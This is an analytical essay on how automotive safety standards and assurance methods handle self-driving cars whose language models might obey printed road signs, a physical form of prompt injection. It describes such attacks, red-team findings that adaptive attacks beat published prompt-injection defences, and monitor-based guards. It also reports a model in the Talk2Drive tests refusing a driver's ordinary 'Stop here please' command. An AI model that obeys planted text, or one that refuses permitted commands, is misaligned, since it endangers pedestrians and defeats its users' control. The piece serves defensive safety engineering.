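Both explanations have the same underlying cause, which is that nobody specified whose instructions the planner may follow. Thomas (2020) lists missing design requirements and flawed assumptions among the causes that STPA can help anticipate. Faded, home-made and optimised signs all reach the planner by the same route, so both teams can work on one scenario that covers all three. They still have to agree who keeps the evidence.

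### A constraint on text

STPA turns each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. The first row of the table yields the software rule already proposed, that text can never cancel a reason to stop. The planner cannot check who wrote a piece of text, so more generally, no text in view may authorise a manoeuvre that the other evidence forbids.

Let E be the set of manoeuvres that the other evidence allows, and T the set that the text allows. The planner may choose only from

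E ∩ T,

the manoeuvres that belong to both sets. If they have none in common, it must choose from E alone. At the occupied crossing, E contains only stopping. A sign that orders the car to proceed allows only driving on, so the sets do not overlap and the car stops. On a clear road, E contains both driving and stopping, and a home-made "stop" sign limits the choice to stopping.

This requires a planner in which developers can separate the two sets. A model such as Alpamayo plans the path itself, so separate software would have to check the finished path and reject it if it enters an occupied space, whatever the reason.

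At least one supplier, Intel's self-driving subsidiary Mobileye, claims to have a check of this kind. In The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked*, the company responded that printed commands would only be a concern for a car that relied solely on a vision-language-action model. In Mobileye's design, two agents each generate a route, and a component called the Guardian checks whether a route is safe and feasible. As the company describes it, this arrangement is close to what the constraint requires. How well it works depends on whether the Guardian gets its evidence from a source other than the model that read the sign.

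### Roadworks signs and a police officer's board

The constraint works well for a roadworks sign that reads "PROCEED WHEN CLEAR". The car waits for the pedestrian before driving on, and it would do the same if "WHEN CLEAR" had faded.

A sign that directs traffic across a solid line to get round a closed lane is harder to handle. If the line counts as evidence that forbids the manoeuvre, the car stops and blocks the road, although a human driver would follow the sign. The constraint has to distinguish obstacles from rules. No text should send the car into a space where a sensor detects a person or object. Text could relax a rule about lane markings if something other than text supported it, such as cones across the normal lane, an up-to-date map or confirmation from remote staff. An attacker can put out cones too, but a car that crossed the line because of them would still brake for anything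 it detected.

At single-lane roadworks on a blind bend, a worker may hold up a board that reads "GO" because drivers cannot see whether the road is clear. The car's sensors detect nothing in the way, so the constraint would not stop the car from obeying a false board and driving towards oncoming traffic. The developers need a further rule for road that the car cannot see. The car could drive slowly enough to stop within half the distance it can see, which leaves the other half for an oncoming vehicle. If the car takes half a second to react at 36 km/h, it travels five metres before braking and seven while braking, so it needs 24 metres of visible road. This assumes that the oncoming vehicle can stop in the same distance.

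Suppose a traffic light is stuck on red and a police officer holds up a board with the words "DRIVE ON". The officer can overrule the light, and a car that stays still will block the junction. Because the red light is a rule, the revised constraint allows the car to go once something besides the words confirms the order. A uniform and gestures are some evidence, but people can buy costumes, and Rahim and colleagues list police hand signals among the rare situations that a car may misinterpret. Remote staff could look at the camera image and decide. If a pedestrian is still on the crossing, the car should wait no matter who holds the board, because an officer who waves traffic on still expects it to avoid pedestrians.

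The revised constraint therefore has three parts:

- Text never authorises the car to enter a space that a sensor reports as occupied.
- Where the car cannot see far enough, text does not authorise a speed at which it could not stop in time.
- Text can relax a traffic rule only with confirmation from another source.

The car may hold up an ambulance while it waits for remote confirmation. The remote worker also becomes another controller who can make mistakes, such as approving a false board after glancing at a small image. Graubohm and colleagues identify remote control as an important source of hazardous behaviour, although they left human errors out of their detailed analysis. A carmaker that adopted the constraint would have to repeat the four steps with the remote worker included.

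### Objections to STPA

STPA takes a lot of work. If each of the 14 unsafe control actions in the study by Graubohm and colleagues led to five scenarios, analysts would need 70 scenarios for a single hazard, before looking for the conditions that trigger them. The researchers built their own tables because neither of the two software tools they tried could document their procedure properly. Thomas (2024) adds in tutorial slides that analysts need training and practice with a qualified instructor.

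Supporters reply that the extra work finds more problems. In slides on subsea systems, Kim cites a trial at the Japanese space agency JAXA in which STPA found everything a fault tree analysis had found on an unmanned spacecraft, as well as design flaws, software errors and dangerous interactions. This is encouraging evidence about coverage, but it comes from one experiment on a different kind of system and does not show that the additional findings justified the expense. Timing may be a better argument, since INCOSE (2021) presents STPA-Sec as a method for the concept stage, when a team could still add a check between the language model and the brakes without redesigning a finished car.

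Another objection to STPA is that it gives no likelihoods, so it can produce a long list of scenarios without indicating which to fix first. It also doesn't assign the ASIL that ISO 26262 requires. The lack of likelihoods matters less for printed commands than for worn brakes, because an attacker can make a rare sign common within days. A developer also doesn't need a probability to justify a cheap software rule that prevents a death. But a carmaker needs one, or at least a feasibility rating, before it pays for a second lidar to resist an expensive laser attack. For that decision, it should rate the STPA scenarios in a HARA and a TARA. This would also let the workflow of Pavlitska and colleagues cover causes outside the perception module.

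The most serious objection for the command-sign example is that the result depends on the analyst. Graubohm and colleagues report earlier criticism that STPA offers too little guidance on drawing the control structure and too little structure for deriving scenarios. They agree, but argue that these problems make the method harder to use without ruling it out. They also warn that if the team overlooks one kind of dangerous behaviour, the analysis will omit every unsafe command that leads to it.

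ISO 21448 may make this worse. Its worked example of STPA lists causal factors without first writing out full scenarios. Graubohm and colleagues think this could severely limit what a team finds, because the analysis covers only known insufficiencies.

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, answers part of the criticism with a formal way to write scenarios, meant to guide new analysts and let reviewers check for gaps. Such a format can show that a team has considered every arrow in its diagram, but not whether any arrows are missing. An analyst who drew the camera only as a source of object positions would get a complete set of scenarios with no printed command in it. To avoid this, the team could draw an arrow into the planner for every output that can change its decision, including a language model's "hints", and trace the content of each output to its original source. The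 sources for the hints include anyone who can put up a sign beside the road.

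## ISO/PAS 8800 and the argument for a machine-learning component

A hazard analysis can produce a constraint such as "text never cancels a reason to stop", but somebody then has to show that the finished software satisfies it. This is difficult for a neural network, because it has no written rules that somebody could check line by line. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, gives carmakers guidance on making that argument. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full International Standard, and it extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without replacing either. It suits a pedestrian detector that a carmaker trains itself, but it helps much less with a language model that the carmaker buys or with an attacker who chooses the scene.

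### From vehicle requirement to AI requirement

ISO/PAS 8800 covers dangerous behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI. Obeying the printed sign is closest to an output insufficiency, because the model's output is inadequate even though nothing has broken.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and all conventional software. In the command-sign example, the language model therefore falls under ISO/PAS 8800 and a conventionally programmed collision check under ISO 26262.

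Developers start by turning a vehicle-level requirement into requirements for the AI. Abbaspour and colleagues work through this for software that decides whether a car is on a road where its hands-off feature may operate. They take three safety-related properties and attach numbers to each:

- **Robustness:** accuracy falls by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by five metres, the camera image is noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog.
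- **Reliability:** at least 99% of decisions are correct by day and night, with at most one wrong decision in ten hours.
- **Fairness:** accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads.

A separate safety analysis, which could use a method such as STPA, adds a requirement to request a safe state whenever the software's confidence drops below 0.80. This requirement is sensible for fog, but it would not help at the crossing, because the model can output "proceed" with complete confidence.

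If a test fails, Skoglund and colleagues look for the root cause in the requirements, the dataset or the design of the model. A failure on the printed sign could involve all three. Perhaps nobody specified whose instructions count, the training pictures contained no home-made signs, or the design mixes scene text with the developer's instructions. Each cause needs a different repair, and adding pictures of signs would not supply a missing requirement.

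The results go into an assurance argument for the AI system, which is built from claims and evidence like any safety case. An August 2024 draft from ISO includes "assurance claim points", places in the argument where the developer justifies confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The assumption that test scenes resemble those on the road should be justified this way, because an attacker can make it false.

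After release, the manufacturer continues to collect field data, reassess the risk and, if necessary, retrain the model. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation. Anyone can copy an adversarial sign in an afternoon, so the manufacturer also needs a faster response than retraining, such as a way to switch off the language model's advice near crossings.

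ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the specification for assuming that developers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, which it says they have not done for Level 3 cars. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) also describes completed safety analyses as a precondition. If the earlier analyses missed the printed command, the AI team will receive no requirement about it and can follow the specification carefully without ever testing a sign.

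### Robustness and deliberate attack

Skoglund and colleagues define robustness as staying safe under "expected variations and disturbances", which includes attacks only if someone decides to count them as expected. The robustness requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues covers only natural disturbances. Skoglund and colleagues test a battery-charge estimator by disturbing its sensor readings. They note that engineers also use this technique to test security, and call it attack injection in that case.

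None of the headings in the contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions attacks or security, so any guidance on them must come under another topic. The introduction relates the specification to five other publications, but ISO/SAE 21434 is not among them. One of the five is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety functions. A draft from BIS, the Indian standards body, appears to be a version of that report and has a section on resilience to adversarial inputs. However, ISO lists what it adapted from the report, such as safety properties and redundancy patterns, and the list does not include resilience to attack.

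The specification names "adversarial testing" under value alignment. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) quote its definition of value alignment, which says an AI system's behaviour should match human values and "the expected human intent of the system". A model that obeys a placard follows the intent of the wrong person, so the printed command fits this heading reasonably well. Feakins and colleagues note that the specification gives the subject only a few short sections. The table gives their reading of the five measures the specification suggests, with an assessment of each for the crossing.

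| Measure | Reading by Feakins and colleagues | Value against a printed command |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Evaluations for harmful capabilities, or for problems in the particular use | High, if the testers put text in the scene |
| Robustness testing | Evaluation on a well-defined task | High, if the disturbances include words |
| Reward modelling | Further training, for example on human feedback | Uncertain, and mostly up to the model's supplier |
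| Value specification | Written instructions to the model | Low, because the sign competes with them |
| Ethical framework | An argument that the system is ethically acceptable | Low, because nobody disputes that the car should stop |

A developer can write a requirement about attacks, but a limit on the average loss of accuracy could miss rare ones. Suppose a home-made "proceed" sign appears on one in 100,000 approaches to a crossing and causes the model to recommend driving on every time. The model's average accuracy falls by 0.001%, well within a 1% allowance. A useful requirement would cover the worst case by stating that the model must not recommend driving on when a pedestrian is on the crossing, whatever text is in view.

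### A model that somebody else trained

According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning but not the details of specific methods. Its detailed guidance on requirements and the draft's worked argument are both for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. A pedestrian detector fits this approach well because its developers choose the pictures, draw boxes around the people and can link each safety requirement to a dataset requirement, such as a minimum number of pedestrians photographed at dusk. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that engineers should also be able to trace a picture back to the requirement it serves.

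A carmaker that buys a vision-language model from an AI company cannot link the model's training data to its own safety requirements. Feakins and colleagues describe such models as "upstream" products, whose data and training the carmaker does not control. The supplier trained the model on text and pictures from across the web, largely to predict the next word, and no requirement about crossings influenced the choice of data. The carmaker cannot inspect the dataset for home-made signs or show that it contained enough of them.

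It can still choose between models, test them in the car, restrict what their output can do and monitor them in use. Feakins and colleagues tried to build a safety argument of this kind for Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. They examined two causes of one hazardous event, delayed steering. The causes were misaligned values and slow responses, and the argument remained incomplete for both.

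The system received 30 spoken commands with each of four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused one, "Stop here please", apologizing that it could not assist. The average time from speech to action was 1.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.1 with GPT-5.2 and 3.7 with Claude Opus 4.5. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, one response took 105 seconds. Transcribing the speech takes more than a second of each average, so a model reading a sign could be faster. Even so, the car in the command-sign example has only 2.3 seconds before it must brake.

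The researchers present this as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. That is the right reading, because the evidence comes from 30 commands on models that have since been replaced by newer ones. They also list prompt injection among the risks outside their argument, so the closest published attempt to argue for a bought-in model under ISO/PAS 8800 does not yet cover printed commands.

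ISO may fill part of the gap. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects to turn the specification into a series of full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements that later parts can refine for particular AI methods. One of those later parts could deal with pretrained models. DIN lists projects for two supporting reports, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, both begun in June 2026. The published scopes do not commit any of these documents to covering deliberate attacks.

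### AMLAS and the SMIRK detector

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for making this kind of argument, in 2021, three years before ISO's specification. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes it as a way to build safety assurance into the development of the model. The six stages of AMLAS are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and a piece of the argument, for which AMLAS supplies a template. Developers also set aside verification data that the people training the model do not use, so that the final test doesn't just measure what the model has memorized.

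None of the six stages deals specifically with attacks. A robustness requirement in the second stage can cover adversarial inputs, and the rest of the method then treats it like any other requirement. If the requirement covers pedestrians in clothing designed to confuse detectors, the dataset needs pictures of such clothing, and verification needs additional pictures. This works for existing patterns but gives little assurance about new ones.

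*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents the safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK's developers applied AMLAS to the camera-based detector and published the complete safety case with the software, which is rare and lets others check the reasoning. They kept the operating conditions very simple and trained the detector on simulated images.

Although the safety case excludes deliberate attacks, it includes a check for unfamiliar input. A second network learns to reproduce the training images, and if it reproduces a new image badly, the system treats that image as unlike anything the detector was trained on. The check might catch some adversarial patterns by accident, but it would probably miss a plain board with one word on it, which looks much like other street furniture.

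How a vehicle responds to an unfamiliar image matters as much as detecting one. An automatic emergency brake that backs up a human driver can reasonably ignore a suspicious image, because braking for a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision. If a driverless car did the same, an attacker could stop it from braking by showing it a strange enough image, so it should slow down instead.

A SMIRK-style argument covers only the detector, so the language model would need a second argument. In its review of work on machine-learning safety, *A Scalable Framework* argues that filling in argument templates by hand may not scale to systems with several learned components. A driverless car has many such components, and a dangerous decision may result from the interaction between two of them.

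### Three thousand trials without a failure

Both methods leave the developer to supply evidence, and much of it comes from counting failures in tests. Suppose a car makes n independent test approaches to an occupied crossing and stops every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

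Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 trials and no failures, p is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The same rule gives the three million approaches needed for the one-in-a-million target in the discussion of ISO 21448.

The limit is weak even for ordinary traffic, since a taxi that meets 50 occupied crossings a day could fail at one every 20 days without contradicting the test. The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 frames from ten drives are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. If the developers change the model after a failure, they have to restart the count with new scenes rather than repeat the same ones.

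The more serious limitation is that p is an average over scenes in the proportions in which the trials contained them. If no scene is more than k times as common on the road as in the trials, the failure rate on the road can be at most k times the failure rate in the trials. The 0.1% limit then changes like this:

| Road compared with the trials | k | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same mix of scenes | 1 | 0.1% |
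| Rain on 20% of approaches instead of 10% | 2 | 0.2% |
| A sign seen in 1 trial in 100 now stands at every approach | 100 | 10% |
| A sign expected in 1 trial in 10,000 now stands at every approach | 10,000 | None |

When k is 1,000 or more, the calculated limit is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out. If the trials could never have produced the sign, k is infinite.

A car that always fails on one particular sign design and never fails otherwise could therefore stop in all 3,000 trials, but an attacker who finds that design would succeed every time. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the weakness.

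### Red teams

A red team searches for failures as an attacker would. One success proves that a weakness exists, even one that 3,000 random trials might miss. The CHAI tests showed that a search can find signs that work as attacks where plain signs fail.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. If 60 independent campaigns all fail, the rule of three limits the success rate of such campaigns to about 5%, but only for teams with the same skill, tools and time. A better team may succeed more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences of language models against prompt injection and similar attacks. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. These attacks used typed text, and signs have to be short and legible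 at a distance, so the rates may not carry over to cars. But the original evaluations used attacks that did not adapt to the defence, and tests of cars can have the same flaw.

A red-team result is good evidence for an attack feasibility rating under ISO/SAE 21434 but poor evidence for a failure probability. For example, a safety case can record that four experts with full access to the model searched for a month and found nothing. This supports the claim that an attack takes more than a month, and reviewers can see what would disprove that claim. A manufacturer whose team searched for a week cannot claim the 17 points that the standard's example scale gives to an attack that takes up to six months.

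Engineers already use some of the same tools as attackers, even when they are not testing for attacks. The AI test methods that Skoglund and colleagues list include searches that use the model's gradients, which were also used to design the stop-sign stickers, and sampling that concentrates on inputs where errors are more likely. A safety team could run these searches on printed text and share the results with its security colleagues.

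### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. In outline, they choose the model's weights to minimize

average over images of [ the largest loss(image + δ) for any allowed change δ ]

The result of a robustness test depends on which changes to the picture the test allows. The standard test allows each colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel picture to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reported one of the best results, with about 74% of pictures classified correctly under attack. Such attacks fool ordinary networks almost every time, but this network still got about one picture in four wrong, even though its developers had trained it against this kind of change.

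A safety case can therefore cite adversarial training as a reason the model improved, but it still needs a test of the finished model. For the printed command, "any allowed change" would have to cover any text a person could print. Developers can train on many examples but cannot search all possible text, so a model that ignores every sign in the training set may still follow one that nobody tried.

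### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given image within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Unlike a red-team result, it covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has thought of.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described a widely used method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They add random noise to many copies of an image and take the most common answer. If at least a share p of all noisy copies gives that answer, no change shorter than

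R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared effects on every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of test images correctly with a guarantee for changes of length up to 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). The limit of 0.5 is still very small. Turning one white pixel black alters three colour values by 1 each, a change of length √3, or about 1.7, which the guarantee does not cover. Black lettering that fills 300 pixels of a white board is a change of length 30, which is 60 times the limit.

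Patch certificates come closer, because they hold for any change within a small area. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, that patch is about 32 by 32 pixels, large enough for a short word. The method masks parts of the image in turn and checks whether the classification stays the same.

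A patch certificate guarantees that the picture's label, which identifies the object, does not change. The printed command can still cause a failure, because it can change how the car responds to the object without changing the label.

Requiring the car's decision to stay the same whatever appears in a small part of the image would not help either, because a "ROAD CLOSED" sign also occupies a small part of the image and should change the decision. Under the certificate, any influence from a patch counts as an error, but a driving model has to act on some text and ignore other text. Which text it should act on depends on who put it there and what else is on the road, and nobody has a formula for that in terms of pixels.

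### A guard around the model

A developer can place the strictest safety requirements on a simple monitor, which engineers can check by ordinary means, instead of on the machine-learning model. Skoglund and colleagues describe a common pattern in which such a monitor supervises a complex component and blocks any output outside a safe range. In their battery example, a neural network estimates the charge, and a conventional monitor blocks the estimate if voltage and temperature point to dangerous overheating. Engineers sometimes call a monitor that contains no AI a safety cage.

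The rule that text never cancels a reason to stop is a monitor of this kind. It works where the certificates fail because it has to cover all outputs of the language model rather than all possible pictures, and those outputs are few once the software has reduced them to driving decisions.

Skoglund and colleagues add the condition that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, or the component keeps some of the safety requirements. This condition is hard to meet in Talk2Drive. When GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to stop, the only reason to stop was the driver's spoken wish, so a monitor that watched the road would have detected no problem. Feakins and colleagues therefore marked the monitor in their argument as incomplete.

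At the crossing, the vehicle should stop for a person whom the sensors can detect, so the monitor can work. The safety argument then depends on the detector. ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS offer suitable guidance for the detector, and random trials give a usable limit in ordinary traffic. Because an attacker may also try to hide the pedestrian, the developer should have the red team attack both the detector and the language model, and test the two attacks together.

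## UL 4600 and the safety case for a whole vehicle

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case of a complete vehicle that drives without human supervision. A carmaker may have good evidence for its pedestrian detector and a separate argument for its language model, but the pedestrian's safety depends on how the two work together. Unlike ISO 21448, UL 4600 covers malicious acts, so a developer cannot exclude the printed sign just because someone put it up deliberately. The standard is much less specific about how convincing the developer's argument must be.

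### Prompts instead of tests

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit standards organization, published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020. The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), has 291 pages. It lists "prompt elements", topics that the developer has to consider when writing the safety case, but sets no tests for a car to pass. Wagner and Carlan (2024) describe these elements in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* as questions such as "Have you considered this?"

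A developer can exclude a topic from the car's operating conditions, but must then argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. In an example from UL (2023), a company that never sends its cars out in snow must still cover an unforecast snowfall in its safety case. The company could argue that the car can safely stop in its lane, and give evidence that snow is so rare in the town where its cars drive that the risk from occasional stops is acceptable.

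A developer could exclude unofficial signs in the same way, but would still have to show that the car responds safely when it encounters one. The argument that such cases are rare would not apply here, because people can put up more signs at any time.

UL 4600 also treats infrastructure, services and support processes as part of the "item" under assessment if the car's safety relies on them, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the roadside sign itself out of scope. A developer that relied on the city to remove unofficial signs would have to include that work in the UL 4600 safety case, presumably with evidence of how quickly the city does it.

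The standard's definition of "safe" is looser than this thoroughness suggests. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that a vehicle is safe under UL 4600 if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. The developer who writes the case therefore also decides how much risk is acceptable. Koopman was a principal contributor to the standard, so this is not a hostile reading. A developer could choose a limit on the average crash rate, and a car that obeys placards might still meet it.

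UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, whereas ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to do so. This matters for attacks because there are many kinds. If 20 kinds of attack each took up a tenth of the acceptable risk, each would look tolerable alone, but their combined risk would be twice the limit.

### Malicious acts and the security plan

UL 4600's published scope covers misleading sensor data, "accidental and malicious physical acts" by people in or near the car, reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, and physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. A faded roadworks sign, a prankster's board and a sign optimised to fool the perception system therefore all belong in the same safety case, whoever put them up.

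The scope of UL 4600 does not mention road signs or printed text. Citing the 2022 edition, Pavlitska and colleagues report in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that the standard explicitly identifies the adversarial vulnerabilities of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

The current edition appeared in March 2023, about two years before the CHAI tests, so it could not reflect their results. In 2021, the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* predicted an update every year or two, but the third edition has now stood for more than three years. UL partly makes up for this by calling its lists non-exhaustive and expecting design teams to add topics relevant to their own vehicle. A team that knows about printed commands should therefore add them without waiting for a fourth edition.

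UL 4600 leaves the details of information security to other standards, but it requires a security plan and includes prompts on security issues that may be unique to autonomous vehicles. The threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434 would fit naturally in that plan. The safety team may leave the altered sign to the security plan when the plan covers only passwords, software updates and radio links. A reviewer can check for this gap by looking in the plan for at least one attacker who never touches a computer.

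UL 4600 leaves a bigger gap around remote staff, because the safety contribution of human operators is out of its scope. If a police officer's board reads "DRIVE ON" and the car asks a remote worker to confirm the order, the standard covers whether the car responds properly to the worker's command, but not whether the worker can judge the board correctly from a camera image. A developer who relies on remote confirmation needs evidence for it from elsewhere.

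### ISO/TS 5083

ISO published its own specification for automated driving in 2025. The reference list of *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes it as covering the safety of automated driving systems, including their design, verification and validation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes it as a holistic safety framework, mainly for SAE Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where nobody has to. The specification extends the principles of ISO 26262 to cars that cannot fall back on a driver.

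Neither the title nor this description mentions malicious acts, false signs, adversarial inputs or a security plan. The link to ISO 26262 doesn't show that they are covered either, because a search for faults misses a false sign. A carmaker should therefore check how ISO/TS 5083 treats deliberate interference before citing it as evidence that printed commands have been addressed. It can use both documents, since UL 4600 lets a developer include conformance with other standards in the safety case.

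### What Aurora and Waymo have published

Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries in the United States, has published the top four levels of its safety case framework. Its top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it, and the fourth, "Resilient", covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* adds that this includes malicious actors and "intentional misuse and abuse".

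The evidence in Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) mostly concerns dangers other than adversarial attacks on perception. Its cybersecurity chapter describes a threat analysis that treats every functional area of the technology as a potential target. The protections it lists are signed software, cryptographic checks on updates, secure links to remote staff and strict limits on access. These are sensible measures against intruders, but they would not stop someone from putting up a false road sign, and the chapter describes no trial with a false sign or a laser. Aurora covers foreseeable misuse in a separate section.

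Some of the driving technology could still help. Aurora encodes clear traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, as "invariants" that its learned planner must follow. A rule that text never overrides a detected pedestrian could take the same form. Aurora also uses a lidar designed to respond only to its own signals. The company presents this as protection against sunlight and other lidars, but a similar feature made some laser attacks harder in the spoofing tests.

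Aurora's most concrete evidence comes from crash simulations. The company examined fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy lorries on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In the 29 cases where its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, the simulations indicated that the system would have prevented the crash. Aurora also tests its software on thousands of variations of crash types that American police have recorded.

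Both sets come from crashes with human drivers, so they are poorly suited to finding attacks that fool only machines, and they are very unlikely to include a driver who obeyed a placard. Aurora's track tests are a better example to follow. The company staged encounters with pedestrians lying in the road because its lorries had not met them on public roads, and it could do the same with home-made signs for the same reason.

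Waymo's posts about its driving software don't specify how much weight the software gives a language model's hint relative to a detected pedestrian. According to Koopman and Widen, the main safety criterion Waymo promotes is positive risk balance, which means causing less harm than human drivers would. A good record on this measure gives valuable evidence about how the cars handle ordinary traffic, but little evidence about how they would handle an attack that nobody has yet tried on them.

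None of this shows that Aurora or Waymo has overlooked printed commands. Aurora describes its framework as hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence, most of which remain private. It deliberately keeps the claims abstract, stating what a vehicle must achieve and leaving its engineers to decide how. UL 4600 does not require a developer to publish its safety case, and a company has good reason not to disclose attacks that work. An outsider can conclude only that the public documents contain no evidence on printed commands. Aurora or Waymo could still publish the claim that no text overrides a detected pedestrian, since this would not help an attacker.

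Wagner and Carlan have published more of the structure, including the first nine levels of a template that any developer can adapt. Its three main branches are arguments that the organization is trustworthy, that the vehicle is safe by design, and that the developer deals with hazards found in operation. But it is a consultancy's template and contains no evidence about a particular car.

### An argument for the crossing

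For the command-sign example, a developer could write a short vehicle-level argument with this structure:

- **Top claim:** the car does not enter an occupied crossing, whatever text is in view.
- **Sub-claim 1:** text cannot authorise motion.
- **Sub-claim 2:** an independent check detects the pedestrian and can apply the brakes.
- **Sub-claim 3:** the developer finds new attacks in service and responds to them.

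The top claim is about a behaviour, so the developer cannot satisfy it by showing a low average crash rate. Neither of the first two sub-claims is sufficient without the other. The table gives the share of approaches on which the car would enter the occupied crossing, assuming that the planner and the check each overlook a pedestrian for long enough to matter on one approach in 1,000, and that the language model always follows the sign.

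| | Check independent of the planner | Check uses the planner's own detections |
|---|---|---|
| Text cannot authorise motion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Text can authorise motion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If either sub-claim fails, the car loses the whole benefit of two protections. As with two sensors, the one-in-a-million figure holds only if the errors are independent.

Each sub-claim needs evidence and a list of defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases. According to Salay and colleagues, a published template for autonomous systems also pairs machine-learning components with monitors and includes a search for defeaters at each step.

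### Sub-claim 1: text cannot authorise motion

The developer first needs to list every route by which the language model's output can reach the planner. Testers can then replace the model with a simple program that always recommends driving on, and put a dummy on the crossing. If the car stops every time, the result does not depend on which signs the testers thought of printing. Reviewers should also check the code to confirm that the software works out which spaces are occupied without using text from the scene.

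An unlisted route would defeat the claim. For example, a software update might let the language model help label objects as well as give advice, and a sign could then affect whether the car detects a pedestrian, so the developer has to repeat the review for each release. If one network does everything from camera image to path, there may be no separate route to inspect, and the rule has to apply to the finished path.

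A false speed limit is easier to overlook because its effect is indirect. It can make the car arrive at the crossing too fast to stop. At 72 km/h, twice the speed in the example, hard braking takes about 28 metres, so a car 30 metres from the crossing has only a tenth of a second to react. "Motion" in the sub-claim should therefore include any increase in speed above what the map and the sensors support.

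### Sub-claim 2: an independent check detects the pedestrian

To support this claim, the check should use a different sensor from the planner, or at least different software, and should be able to brake even if the planner does not. The developer also needs a count of the approaches on which the check and the planner both missed the same pedestrian, because separate miss rates can hide common causes. The evidence should also include robustness tests of the detector, and track tests showing that the complete car begins braking within the available 2.3 seconds, with the sign in place and with an attack on the check's sensor.

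Two incidents that Koopman and Widen describe suggest less obvious defeaters. In one, a robotaxi following an articulated bus detected the back half, but its tracking software ignored that half in favour of the front, and the car drove into the back of the bus. A high detection rate is therefore not enough if later software can discard a correct detection.

In the other incident, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but hit the person. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. At the crossing, a pedestrian who disappears from the data should therefore remain a reason to stop until the sensors confirm that the space is clear.

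Needless stops can lead the developer to weaken the check. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, often because a car had immobilized itself to avoid a crash. UL 4600 includes property damage and other serious losses in its definition of risk, so the developer has good reason to reduce such stops. The easiest way is to make the check less sensitive, which also makes it more likely to miss a pedestrian. The developer should therefore re-examine this sub-claim after any change to the check's threshold.

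### Sub-claim 3: new attacks found in service

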